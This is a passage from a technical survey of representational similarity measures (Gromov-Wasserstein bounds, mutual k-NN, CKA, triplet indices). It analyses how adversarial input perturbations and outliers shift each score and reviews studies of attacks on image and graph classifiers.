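*A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) lists two other bounds by Mémoli and says that the third still needs a computationally intensive transport step. The first bound describes each input by a single number, such as its average distance to the others. The second pools all the distances in each matrix and compares the two pools. As *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* (2026) notes, this ignores information about individual points, such as which input a distance starts from. Neither bound can exceed the third. For example, the points 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 on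 a line have the same fifteen distances between them as 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17, so the second bound is 0. The third bound is about 0.94, because the point at 0 in the first set has distances 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 to the others, and no point in the second set has those same distances.

### Different structures with the same lists of distances

The third bound can also be 0 for different structures. Suppose one network arranges six inputs in a ring, with each input at distance 1 from its two neighbours and 1.4 from the other three, and another arranges them in two groups of three, with distance 1 inside a group and 1.4 between groups. Both arrangements are possible for activation vectors in five dimensions. In both networks, every input has two others at distance 1 and three at 1.4, so all the entries of C are 0, and so is the bound.

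GW distinguishes a ring of six inputs from two groups of three. Dividing the ring into two such groups cuts at least two of its six links, so no relabelling makes the distance matrices agree. With squared differences, GW is about 0.036. If inputs 1 to 6 follow the ring and inputs 1, 2 and 3 form one of the groups, mutual k-NN at k = 2 is 2/3.

Fixing the matching to the true pairing does not help, because all the entries of C are 0. The same happens with the two classifiers that each collapse 1,000 photographs into ten equidistant groups, with the groupings chosen independently. Each photograph has 100 distances of 0 and 900 distances of 1 in both networks, so every entry of C is again 0. The true pairing is useful for comparing distances only if each distance stays labelled with the input at its other end.

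An input can also be described by its neighbours' neighbourhoods, as in the Weisfeiler-Lehman test for graphs, which repeatedly labels each node according to its neighbours' labels. This test cannot separate the ring from the two groups either, because every node has exactly two close neighbours in both. *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein* proves that adding such rounds of labelling to the inner comparison of the third bound does not change its value.

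How often the bound fails depends on the kind of structure. In *Gromov-Monge Quasi-metrics and Distance Distributions*, Mémoli and Needham (2018) study a similar bound for a variant of GW that matches points by a map, without splitting their weight. They prove that for tree-shaped networks of line segments, the bound fails only in exceptional cases, because a random tree almost surely has lists of distances that distinguish it from every other tree. Pooled distances can fail to distinguish two different smooth closed curves, even when both are close to a perfect circle. These results do not cover activations, but a classifier whose classes are nearly equidistant is close to the exceptional case, because its inputs have almost the same lists of distances.

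Few studies appear to compare trained networks by this kind of transport. *Geometry matters* (2025) uses a related idea, Ollivier-Ricci curvature, to study how well representations align. This curvature is defined for two linked nodes of a graph. One spreads equal weight over the neighbours of each node and computes the Wasserstein distance W between the two neighbourhoods. The curvature is 1 − W/d, where d is the distance between the nodes. It tends to be positive inside a tight cluster, where the neighbourhoods overlap, and negative for a link that bridges two clusters. For example, if the bridge is the only path between the clusters, each end has two other neighbours, and all links have length 1, then W is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. The transport takes place within one representation, where distances between inputs are available, so it needs no matching between networks.

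Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Lehman distances and the tree mover's distance compare two graphs by transporting the neighbourhoods of one onto those of the other. One could apply them to the nearest-neighbour graphs of two layers. As with Gromov-Wasserstein (GW), shuffling the inputs would not provide a null baseline if the measure can rematch them freely, because it could undo the shuffle.

### Who is near, and how near

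Mutual k-NN uses only the identities of the neighbours, while the third bound uses only their distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how far networks agree on each. The hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues (2024), is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation. Gröger and colleagues (2026) had earlier found that, after correcting for chance, mutual k-NN still rises with model size, but the rise in CKA and several other scores largely disappears. They concluded that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods.

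You and colleagues objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because mutual k-NN is local and uses identities, whereas CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses numerical values. To separate the two, they introduced a score that uses identities but spans all inputs. For each representation, they link the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, skipping any pair already connected, until all inputs are joined. This gives a minimum spanning tree with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links common to both trees. In the toy case, both trees consist of the links ab and bc, so the score is 1, compared with 2/3 for mutual k-NN at k = 1.

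They then added distances to both scores. Each shared neighbour or shared link no longer counts as 1 but as

w = exp(−|log A_ij − log B_ij| / τ),

after dividing each distance matrix by its 90th percentile. If one distance is r times the other, with r at least 1, then w = r^(−1/τ). A factor of two costs half the weight at τ = 1 and practically all of it at τ = 0.1.

The experiment compared 12 language models with 17 vision transformers (204 pairs) on 1,024 images and their texts from Wikipedia, with k = 10. The score for a pair of models was the highest over all pairs of layers. To correct for chance, You and colleagues shuffled the texts 500 times, recomputed this maximum each time, and used the 95th percentile of the results, c, as a threshold. They replaced each score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with 0 if s was below c.

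Without a distance requirement, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both measures, and larger models generally scored higher. The next table shows how much of the average score remained as the requirement became stricter.

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 1% | Mutual k-NN retained | Tree overlap retained | Significant pairs, k-NN | Significant pairs, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
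| 1 | 0.99 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | practically 0 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

Some decline is inevitable, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because a smaller τ reduces the weight of every mismatch. The strictest settings also require more precision than anyone would expect from an image model and a language model trained separately. The better test is whether larger models still score higher than smaller ones. You and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between size and score within each family of models. This correlation stays the same if all the scores shrink by the same factor.

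| Size of | Score | No distances | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mutual k-NN | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| Language model | Tree overlap | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Vision model | Mutual k-NN | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.623 | 0.363 |
| Vision model | Tree overlap | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | 0.590 | −0.174 |

The trend weakens in all four rows, and the weakening is significant in tests that shuffled the size labels within families. Each family has only three to five models, so the individual correlations are crude. At τ = 0.1, the correlation with language model size has fallen by about half or more, but the correlation with vision model size has barely changed for mutual k-NN. Larger vision models therefore do seem to agree better with language models about moderately precise distances, and the contrast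 between identities and distances is a matter of degree.

The overall pattern held when You and colleagues changed the percentile used for scaling, replaced distances with cosines, or estimated distances along the curved surface on which the activations may lie. It also appeared in 143 pairings of a video or image model with a language model, tested on videos and text.

Their claim that the agreement is global as well as local has weaker support. When no distances are tied, the spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. You and colleagues illustrate the tree's global character with two well-separated clusters. For k = 10, each cluster has 11 inputs, and 20 of the tree's 21 links lie inside a cluster. A score based largely on such short links was bound to resemble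 mutual k-NN, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. The study also checked distances only on shared neighbours and shared links, most of which are likely to be short, so it does not show how well the models agree on the long distances that dominate RSA and GNSA.

If the pattern is general, transport between lists of distances compares networks by the distances, which are what they have least in common, and ignores which inputs are neighbours, where they are most similar. The lists might still be more similar than these results suggest, since two sorted lists can match even when the distances between particular inputs differ.

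## How far a perturbed input can move each score

Perturbing an input can change a similarity score only by changing activation vectors. How far the score can move therefore depends on how far those vectors move and how strongly any one of them can affect the score.

### From ε to η

If an attacker changes an input by at most ε, a layer's activation vector moves by a distance η of at most Lε. Here L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network up to that layer stretches a small change near that input.

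Most changes to an input are stretched far less than these limits allow. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, with weights that all have the same size w but mixed signs. If every value shifts up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the unit's activation typically moves by about 55wε, where 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. An attacker who matches the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight moves the activation by 3,072wε, about 55 times as far. Adversarial attacks search for such directions, so the limits are useful here even though they greatly overstate the effect of random noise.

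L is hard to calculate for a deep network, but one can apply the limits below without it by running the clean and the altered input through the network and measuring η.

### Small moves by every input

If two activation vectors each move by at most η, the distance between them changes by at most 2η. It changes by the full 2η when each vector moves η directly away from the other.

This limits how much the GW distance can change. Matching every input in the clean representation to itself in the perturbed one is a valid transport plan, and under it each distance differs from its partner by at most 2η. The GW distance between the two representations, which is the square root of the mismatch, is therefore at most 2η. By the triangle inequality, the GW distance to any other network also changes by at most 2η, provided the distance matrices aren't rescaled. Mémoli and colleagues call an upper limit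 of this kind a stability result. These limits add, so if the second network's activations also move by up to η′, the total change is at most 2η + 2η′.

For ordinary Euclidean distances, averaging over all pairs lowers the limit from 2η to √2 · η, because three inputs cannot all move directly away from one another. A classifier with two tight classes of equal size reaches this lower limit exactly if an attack pushes each class away from the other by η. The lower bound built from sorted lists of distances has the same limits, because it never exceeds GW and also satisfies the triangle inequality.

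The inputs can change a lot while GW changes little. In the toy case, moving b by a third of the cloud's width turns model X into model Y, but GW stays at 0.

For the soft matching distance, one matches every unit to itself. The squared distances between the old and new tuning curves then add up to the sum of all squared changes in the activation matrix, which is at most nη². Each unit has weight 1/d_X, so

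change in d_soft ≤ η√(n/d_X).

With 1,000 inputs and 512 units, this limit is 1.4η. It grows with n because the distance sums differences over inputs without averaging them. The same argument without the unit weights gives a limit of η√n for the Procrustes distance, again without rescaling.

CKA has a limit as well, although it takes more work. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables of inner products, and these angles satisfy the triangle inequality. Let s be the standard deviation of the activations along their direction of largest variation. Expanding the perturbed table of inner products shows that the angle θ between the clean and perturbed tables satisfies

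sin θ ≤ 2(η/s) + (η/s)².

If η is a tenth of s, the CKA between the clean and perturbed layer is at least 0.978, so CKA is quite stable when all inputs move slightly. But the movement should be measured against s, the spread along a single direction, and in a layer with many units s can be far smaller than the typical distance between two inputs.

### The gap around a neighbourhood

A neighbour set, by contrast, either changes or stays exactly the same. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) proves that an input keeps its k nearest neighbours if the gap between its k-th and (k+1)-th smallest distances exceeds 4η. The distance to a neighbour can grow by 2η and the distance to a non-neighbour can shrink by 2η, so a smaller gap might close.

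The threshold of 4η cannot be lowered. In model X of the toy case, b lies at distance 1 from a and 2 from c, a gap of 1. With η = 1/4, if b and c each move 1/4 towards each other and a moves 1/4 away from b, both distances become 1.5. A smaller gap is enough when fewer inputs move. If only b moves, it keeps its neighbours as long as the gap exceeds 2η, and if only a or only c moves, the gap need only exceed η.

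In practice these gaps are tiny. Sumiya calculated them for 585 particles in a simulated fluid, each described by two standardised coordinates, at three moments in time. With k = 5, the smallest of the 1,755 gaps was about four millionths, so the guarantee for the whole set covers only moves of up to one millionth. The gaps shrink relative to the neighbour distances as the dimension grows. If inputs fill a space of dimension m evenly, the gap after the k-th neighbour is typically about 1/(km) of the distance to that neighbour. For k = 10 and m = 20 that is half a per cent, so η would have to stay below roughly an eighth of a per cent of that distance.

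Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use a similar condition to compare two models in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They note that it certifies fewer inputs as the evaluation set grows, because the gaps shrink.

An input that loses the guarantee can still keep most of its neighbours, and one swap at k = 10 lowers its score by only 0.1. To describe what typically happens, Shi and colleagues choose any threshold distance in the second representation, then count the old neighbours that now lie beyond it and the outsiders that now lie within it. The number of replaced neighbours is always between these two counts. If both counts are three, exactly three of the ten neighbours have been replaced and the overlap is 0.7. The same reasoning applies to a clean layer and its perturbed copy. The overlap then depends on how many inputs cross the threshold, and the size of the largest move matters only through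 those crossings.

As with neighbours, the order of a triplet's two distances from the same input cannot change if they differ by more than 4η. When every input moves, the triplet index can therefore change by at most the share of triplets whose two distances are within 4η of each other. That share may be close to 1 in layers where most distances are nearly equal.

### Large moves by a few inputs

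Now let only a fraction f of the inputs move. A share 2f(1 − f) of the ordered pairs contains one moved input, and those distances change by at most η. A share f² contains two, and those change by at most 2η. Averaging the squares gives a GW limit of

η√(2f + 2f²).

For f = 2% this is 0.20η. (The Euclidean version is η√(2f), which rounds to the same number.)

The factor is small, but both the limit and GW itself grow without bound as η grows. If all the moved inputs end up at one distant place, about 4% of the pairs have a distance close to η. The clean representation has no such distances, so no plan can match them to similar ones, and the GW distance between the clean and perturbed representations is close to 0.198η.

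Soares and colleagues prove that the triplet similarity index, by contrast, changes by at most the share of triplets with at least one moved input, which is about 1 − (1 − f)³ when a fraction f of the inputs move. For f = 2%, this limit is 0.059, however far the inputs move and whichever distance measure is used. The corresponding limit for the quadruplet index is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 0.078.

| Score | All inputs move by up to η | Share f moves by up to η | f = 2% |
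|---|---|---|---|
| GW, with the root | 2η | η√(2f + 2f²) | 0.20η |
| Soft matching distance | η√(n/d_X) | η√(fn/d_X) | 0.14η√(n/d_X) |
| Procrustes distance | η√n | η√(fn) | 0.14η√n |
| GNSA with a fixed divisor r | 2η/r | 2fη/r | 0.04η/r |
| Triplet index | share of triplets within 4η | 1 − (1 − f)³ | 0.059 |
| Quadruplet index | share of quadruplets within 4η | 1 − (1 − f)⁴ | 0.078 |

The table leaves out mutual k-NN because moving a few inputs can change it by almost its full range. In a space with many dimensions, the centre of a cloud of points is closer to every point than the points are to one another. For normally distributed points in 500 dimensions, the typical distance is about 32 between two points and 22 from a point to the centre. If ten of 1,000 inputs move to the centre, they become the ten nearest neighbours of all the others, and mutual k-NN with k = 10 falls from 1 to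 nearly 0. This moves only 1% of the inputs, each by less than the typical distance between two inputs. The same change would move the triplet index by at most 0.03.

### Divisors that spread an outlier

The limits for the distance-based scores assume unscaled representations, but most studies rescale them. If the scaling factor depends on the perturbed inputs, one outlier changes every entry of the distance matrix.

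Suppose 1,000 inputs all lie at distance 1 from one another, and an alteration makes one activation vector ten times as long. GNSA divides distances by the length of the longest vector, so the distances between the other 999 inputs shrink to a tenth of their former value. The GNSA between the clean and perturbed layers is then about 1.27. Using the clean layer's divisor for both layers gives only 0.017. Someone looking at the per-input values would see that all 1,000 had changed and could not tell which input the attacker had altered.

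Some of the GW studies divide by the mean distance, which reduces a perturbed input's effect on the score but doesn't limit it. One input among 1,000 would have to move about 500 times the typical distance away to double the mean.

Quantiles are more robust to a few perturbed inputs. The 98th percentile of the vector lengths, which Ebadulla and colleagues recommend, is safe until 2% of the inputs move outwards. The 90th percentile of all distances is safe until about 5% do, and the median distance until about 29% do, because each moved input affects its distances to all the others. Scaling every activation vector to length 1, as Shi and colleagues do, also solves the problem, because no vector can then move by more than 2. But it magnifies changes to short vectors. If the original vector has length 0.1, a move of only 0.1 can change its direction considerably.

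The correlation version of soft matching also rescales each unit's centred responses, dividing them by their length. If one input produces an enormous response in every unit of a layer, it dominates all of that layer's tuning curves. The correlations between units in two layers fall towards 0 when the outlier occurs in only one of them. If the same input is an outlier in both layers, any two units have a correlation close to 1 or −1, regardless of their responses to the other inputs.

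### Moving CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some of the inputs move together in one direction. As they move farther away, the inner products come to depend only on which inputs have moved, and everything else about the layer becomes negligible. Let f be the fraction that moves, m the average of those inputs' centred activation vectors before the move, and E the average squared length of all the centred vectors. The CKA between the original and the altered layer then approaches

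f/(1 − f) · ‖m‖²/E · √D,

where D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the layer really uses. If λ stands for the variance along each principal component, D = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

The limit is 0.0005 for moving a single input of average length among 10,000 in a layer with D = 25, and 1/3 for moving one of ten tight, equidistant classes. The direction of the move does not affect the limit.

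Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then slid the second cube away. This changes nothing within either cube and keeps the cubes separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. They were surprised that such small shifts were enough. The role of s may explain it. Two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, but the standard deviation along the most variable direction is only about 0.6, so a shift of 5 is small compared with the distance between points but large compared with that standard deviation.

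The next experiment used the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The representations of all the images in one class were moved in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both the original and the moved representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to move much farther.

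Researchers often plot the CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a map. In the third experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a network to produce a map of their choice while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% when they pushed the CKA between all layers up, and 85.4% when they pushed it down. They could also make the map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the last hidden layer of the network with uniformly high CKA, a group of images from one class had moved far from everything else, although the training procedure didn't specify this change.

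These experiments changed activations or weights directly. An attacker who can only alter inputs must stay within Lε, so the results don't show that a small change to a photograph can drive CKA to 0. Davari and colleagues say that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications. They worry most about models whose training nobody controlled, such as those downloaded from public collections. But outliers also occur without an attacker, and they cite earlier work in which a few dominant images produced the high CKA between late layers of large networks.

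### An outlier as everybody's neighbour

Soares and colleagues compared several scores under the same kind of disturbance. They used two datasets, 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and a vision transformer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each, they moved 2% of the points in random directions, by increasing multiples of the average distance between points, and compared the altered set with the original.

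The triplet and quadruplet indices stayed close to their guaranteed minimums, about 0.94 for triplets. CKA fell almost to 0, as the formula of Davari and colleagues suggests. Mutual k-NN also fell almost to 0, which is more surprising because 98% of the points had not moved and the outliers were far from all of those points.

This happens because the standard implementation ranks neighbours by inner product, with the largest counted as the nearest. A very long vector has a very large inner product with every input on its side of the origin, so it becomes a hub, a neighbour of a large part of the dataset. The artificial data had 20 outliers, and an average input has about half of them on its side, which is enough to fill all ten places in its neighbourhood.

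When Soares and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance, mutual k-NN stayed near 1 even for extreme outliers. They add that this gives no general guarantee, and the example of ten inputs at the centre of the cloud shows why. Outliers in random directions are a mild test for Euclidean neighbours because inputs that land in empty space displace few neighbours, and an attacker would try to move them somewhere crowded instead. Any report of a mutual k-NN score on perturbed inputs should therefore include the method for choosing neighbours.

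### Transport that leaves something behind

GW is sensitive to outliers because its transport plan has to move all of the weight, including the weight on outliers. Outlier-robust variants relax that requirement. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) attributes the same sensitivity in the ordinary Wasserstein distance to the transport plan's fixed row and column totals.

Partial GW leaves out a share t of each side and aligns the rest. Gong, Nietert and Goldfeld (2025), in *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, imagine an adversary who may replace a share t of each dataset with anything at all, and ask how well one can still estimate the GW distance between the clean datasets. With ordinary GW the error can be arbitrarily large. With partial GW it is at most of order

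σ² · t^(1/2 − 2/q)

if the clean activation vectors have a typical size of σ and a bounded q-th moment, meaning that very long vectors are rare (a larger q makes them rarer). They prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

For q = 4, the exponent in that guarantee is 0, so the limit on the error does not shrink as the contamination gets smaller. For q = 8 it is 1/4, so dividing the contaminated share by 16 only halves the limit. The guarantee also covers only the distance. Gong and colleagues do not address the robustness of the transport plan, so the guarantee does not extend to the matching rate, which was the better evidence of shared structure.

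Partial GW has other costs:

- It is 0 for any two representations that differ only in a share t of their inputs, up to a rotation or another change that preserves distances.
- It violates the triangle inequality. Suppose layer 1 maps every input to 0, layer 2 moves a share t of them to 1, and layer 3 moves a further share t to 2. Partial GW is 0 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 2 and 3, but not between 1 and 3. A string of changes that each cost nothing can therefore add up to a real difference.
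- At t = 1/3 the guarantee disappears. The adversary can copy a third of each dataset into the other, after which the two differ in only a third of their weight, and trimming removes that third. Even completely different datasets then have a distance of 0. Another estimator in the same paper survives up to 1/2 but is harder to compute.

Unbalanced GW, from *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance* (2020), lets the optimisation determine the discarded share instead of fixing it in advance. A plan may miss its row and column totals but incurs a penalty for doing so, so it drops an outlier when that adds less to the objective than matching it would. *Outlier-Robust Gromov-Wasserstein for Graph Data* (2023) criticises the resulting dependence on the size of the penalty, because one parameter has to limit both the influence of outliers and the distortion of the totals. It proposes a version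 with a separate parameter for each, which gives the user more parameters to choose.

These methods cannot identify which inputs an attacker altered. They leave out whichever weight makes the mismatch smallest, and that weight may belong to clean inputs on which the networks really differ. When the experimenter altered the inputs, the altered rows are known, and it is simpler to compute the score with and without them. Partial transport would not fix soft matching either, because an outlying input adds a large value to every unit's tuning curve, and discarding a few units does not remove it.

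### Latent functional maps

Another way to limit the influence of distant inputs is to compare graphs of near neighbours. *Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) links each input to its nearest neighbours in each representation. It then computes the eigenvectors of each graph's Laplacian matrix whose values change least between linked inputs. One eigenvector might, for instance, be high on animals and low on vehicles.

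A functional map C is a matrix that translates patterns on one graph into patterns on the other. One fits it using information that the two graphs are known to share, such as a few paired inputs or class labels. If the two representations have the same shape, the translation preserves inner products between patterns, and CᵀC is diagonal. The similarity score is

1 − ‖off-diagonal part of CᵀC‖² / ‖CᵀC‖².

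Fumero and colleagues repeated the experiment of moving one CIFAR-10 class. As the class moved farther away, CKA fell and their score stayed high. The distortion that the map C introduces for each image was concentrated on the class they had moved, so it also showed where the change was. Their method was slightly more accurate than CKA on the usual check of matching layers between ten networks.

The stability follows largely from the construction, because a class that moves as a block keeps nearly all of its internal links, and how far it moves has little effect on which links remain. The score can also be perfect when the matrix C shrinks some patterns or loses them altogether, since CᵀC can still be diagonal. Fumero and colleagues report that performance can depend on the number of patterns used, with no known rule for choosing it, and that the method assumes a full correspondence between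 the two sets of inputs. It therefore does not cover a subset that exists on only one side.

### Whether a score should react

Fumero and colleagues consider it a success that their score stays high when a class moves, because a linear classifier can still separate the classes. Soares and colleagues consider almost the same behavior a failure. In their example, three tight clusters lie far apart, with the third nearer to the first than to the second. The third cluster moves as a block until it is nearer to the second. Mutual k-NN, with k one less than the cluster size, stays at 1. The triplet index falls to about 0.78 or lower, because every comparison that involves all three clusters reverses.

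The two judgements rest on different purposes. If the clusters are cats, dogs and lorries, moving the cat cluster from beside the dogs to beside the lorries need not affect a classifier's accuracy, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether two models place cats near the same other classes. Likewise, the drop in CKA that Davari and colleagues observed is a defect only if one wants to measure which classes a linear classifier can separate. A score's sensitivity to a single image is harder to defend, since no sensible purpose requires one image in 10,000 to determine the whole score.

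Soares and colleagues also consider two clusters that are very far apart and shuffle the inputs within one of them. CKA and mutual k-NN (again with k one less than the cluster size) both stay at or near 1. An attack that scrambled the images within each class would barely change either score.

A ceiling like the one for the triplet index also limits how far genuine differences on a few inputs can move a score. Suppose two models agree perfectly on 98% of the inputs and have nothing in common on the remaining 2%, which might be all the photographs taken at night. About 94% of the triplets contain none of these photographs, so the models agree on them. The models agree by chance on about half of the other triplets. The triplet index is then 0.97, and a little noise spread over all the inputs could produce the same value.

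Averaging the triplets separately for each input makes the difference visible again. The share of triplets that agree is about 0.98 for those starting from an ordinary photograph and about 0.5, the value for unrelated representations, for those starting from a night photograph.

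## One model on clean and attacked inputs

To study an attack on a single model, one compares X, the activations for the clean inputs, with X′, the activations for the attacked versions of the same inputs. Both matrices have the same units in the same order, so subtracting X from X′ makes sense, which it would not for two separately trained models. The simplest score is the displacement, the average distance the activation vectors move.

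Most similarity scores do not measure all of this movement. The next table shows three imaginary attacks on model X of the toy case, which maps a, b and c to 0, 1 and 3. Displacement is the root mean square of the distances that the three inputs' representations move. The Wasserstein distance is between the clean and attacked point clouds, which lie in the same space, and its transport plan may match the clean point of any input to the attacked point of any other.

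| Attacked positions of a, b, c | Displacement | Wasserstein | RSA | GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2.45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 2.52 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |

The last attack produces a mirror image of the clean cloud. RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance show no change, but point a now lies where point c was, so a classifier applied to this layer would give a the label of c. Rotation invariance is reasonable when comparing two models, because their axes have no known correspondence, but within one model it discards the movement that affects the rest of the network.

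Displacement, the distance between X and X′, is weak evidence of how an attack changes the model's distance to another representation Y. For any score that satisfies the triangle inequality, a small displacement means that the distance to Y hardly changes. If the displacement is large, the attack may have moved X towards Y or away from it. The first attack in the table turns model X into model Y of the toy case, so the difference between the two models disappears. Two models can also both resist an attack and still arrange the inputs in unrelated ways.

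### Images that leap to another class

Real attacks can come close to the mirror-image case. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until they reached neural collapse, where each class shrinks almost to a point in the second-to-last layer and these points are equally far apart. Ordinary attacks with ε = 8/255 destroyed the neural collapse. They also spread the images unevenly over the wrong classes, so Su and colleagues added attacks that aim at chosen classes and keep the class sizes equal. The attacked images then landed almost exactly on the point of the target class.

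In the ideal case, where each class sits at one point and the points are equidistant, GW between the clean and attacked layers is 0, although every image has changed class. Pairing each image with its attacked version reveals the change only in some cases. If all cats become dogs, all dogs become lorries and so on, the distance between every pair of images stays the same, so RSA, CKA, GNSA and Procrustes also show no change, though accuracy falls to zero. If each image moves to one of the other nine classes at random, the mean squared change in distance under the true pairing is about 0.18, the same as for two unrelated groupings. Displacement is large in both cases.

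After adversarial training, by contrast, the class points for clean and attacked training images coincided, though with more spread within each class. In the standard networks, the attacks affected early layers less than late ones. A classifier that assigned each attacked image to the nearest clean class average still had significant accuracy in early layers. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found that the distance between clean and attacked representations mostly grows with depth.

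### Graph networks under attack

Ebadulla and colleagues used GNSA, the average difference between two rescaled distance matrices, to study attacks on graph networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and an attacker can alter the links. The study covered a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) and four variants designed to be robust: SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, GRAND and ProGNN. The attacks changed between 5% and 25% of the graph, and at each level the researchers compared a network's outputs on the clean graph with its outputs on the altered one.

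The experiments used two types of attack. In an evasion attack, the network trains on the clean graph and is then run on the altered one, so its weights stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the network trains on the altered graph, so the comparison is between two networks with different weights. Some of the GNSA between them would appear even if both had trained on the clean graph, and that amount is the proper baseline for the poisoning scores.

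As poisoning altered more of the graph, GNSA rose much as the misclassification rate did, and its ranking of the five networks by vulnerability was in line with earlier studies. The shared rise is weak evidence, because almost any measure of damage increases as an attack gets stronger. The ranking of different networks at the same attack strength is more informative. But GNSA was computed on the networks' outputs, and a node can't change class unless its output changes, so some agreement between GNSA and the misclassification rate was to be expected.

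SVD-GCN was the exception. It replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the dominant patterns of links. Its accuracy under evasion made it appear robust, but its GNSA was far higher than expected from its misclassification rate. Ebadulla and colleagues then examined the 50 nodes whose classification confidence fell most, and among these SVD-GCN had the highest GNSA per node of all five networks. It also had many more boundary nodes after the attack, meaning nodes that the network classified with low confidence and that lay close to the border between classes.

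Ebadulla and colleagues conclude that GNSA can reveal weaknesses that accuracy does not. On this reading, the attack moved many nodes towards the decision boundary but not across it, and a better attack would move them across. They cite Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022), whose attacks, adapted to each defence, caused SVD-GCN to fail catastrophically.

This is a plausible account of one network, but the failure was already known when the scores were computed. The boundary nodes and the falling confidence are not independent support for GNSA, because all three come from the same output vectors. Confidence alone would have indicated a problem, and it also shows whether a node moved towards the boundary or away from it. GNSA gives the same value for equal changes in distance in either direction. A fairer test would be to compute GNSA for many defences under ordinary attacks and then check whether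 it predicts which ones fail under adapted attacks.

### Large changes that do no harm

The competing explanation is that a representation can change a great deal without any loss of function. Ebadulla and colleagues concede in general that their measure can find large differences between data that differ in structure but are similar in function. A classifier only needs to keep each input on the right side of its decision boundaries, so a node can move far within its own region without changing the classification.

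In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), Dapello, Feather and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50 image classifier, an adversarially trained one, and VOneResNet50, whose first stage imitates the primate visual cortex and adds random noise. For each of 100 photographs, they made 50 slightly altered versions (up to ε = 8/255) and measured the width of the resulting cloud of activations at successive layers.

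Adversarial training kept the clouds at about the same width throughout the network, while in the standard and noisy networks they grew. The noisy network is still more robust than the standard one, apparently because its activations vary even when the same clean photograph is shown repeatedly. Under weak attacks, the activations stay within this normal variation, which later layers have already learned to tolerate. In the standard network, a clean photograph always gives the same activations, so later layers have not learned to tolerate any displacement from them.

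We therefore have to judge the size of a displacement against the variation that the model handles without error. Part of the width of the noisy network's cloud comes from the noise itself rather than the attack, but ranking these networks by how much their clouds grow would still miss the benefit of the noise.

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tested six models that map graphs from different fields into one space. An attacker with access to the inputs broke three of them. Whether an attack succeeded depended on how directly the later part of the model used the shifted representation. Accuracy on clean inputs did not predict which attacks would succeed.

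*Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that adding weak random noise to images moved CLIP's representations of attacked images less than those of clean ones. A defence that treated a stable representation as a sign of a clean image would therefore have accepted the attacked images.

These results do not settle the case of SVD-GCN. Its GNSA was a good reason to look for a stronger attack, and one existed. Dapello and colleagues' noisy network shows why the search could also have found nothing.

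### Displacement measured in three dimensions

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared geometry with accuracy across 48 networks in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. All were small fully connected networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained three networks on clean images only and the other 45 on attacked images, using three types of attack (FGSM, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) at five strengths from "Extreme Low" to "Extreme High", with three random seeds for each combination.

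They recorded the 64-unit layer for 1,000 test images before and after each type of attack and calculated three scores:

- Normalised displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked representations, divided by the median distance between two clean images.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the clean and attacked clouds differ as distributions. It ignores the pairing, so images that trade places do not affect it.
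- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean images.

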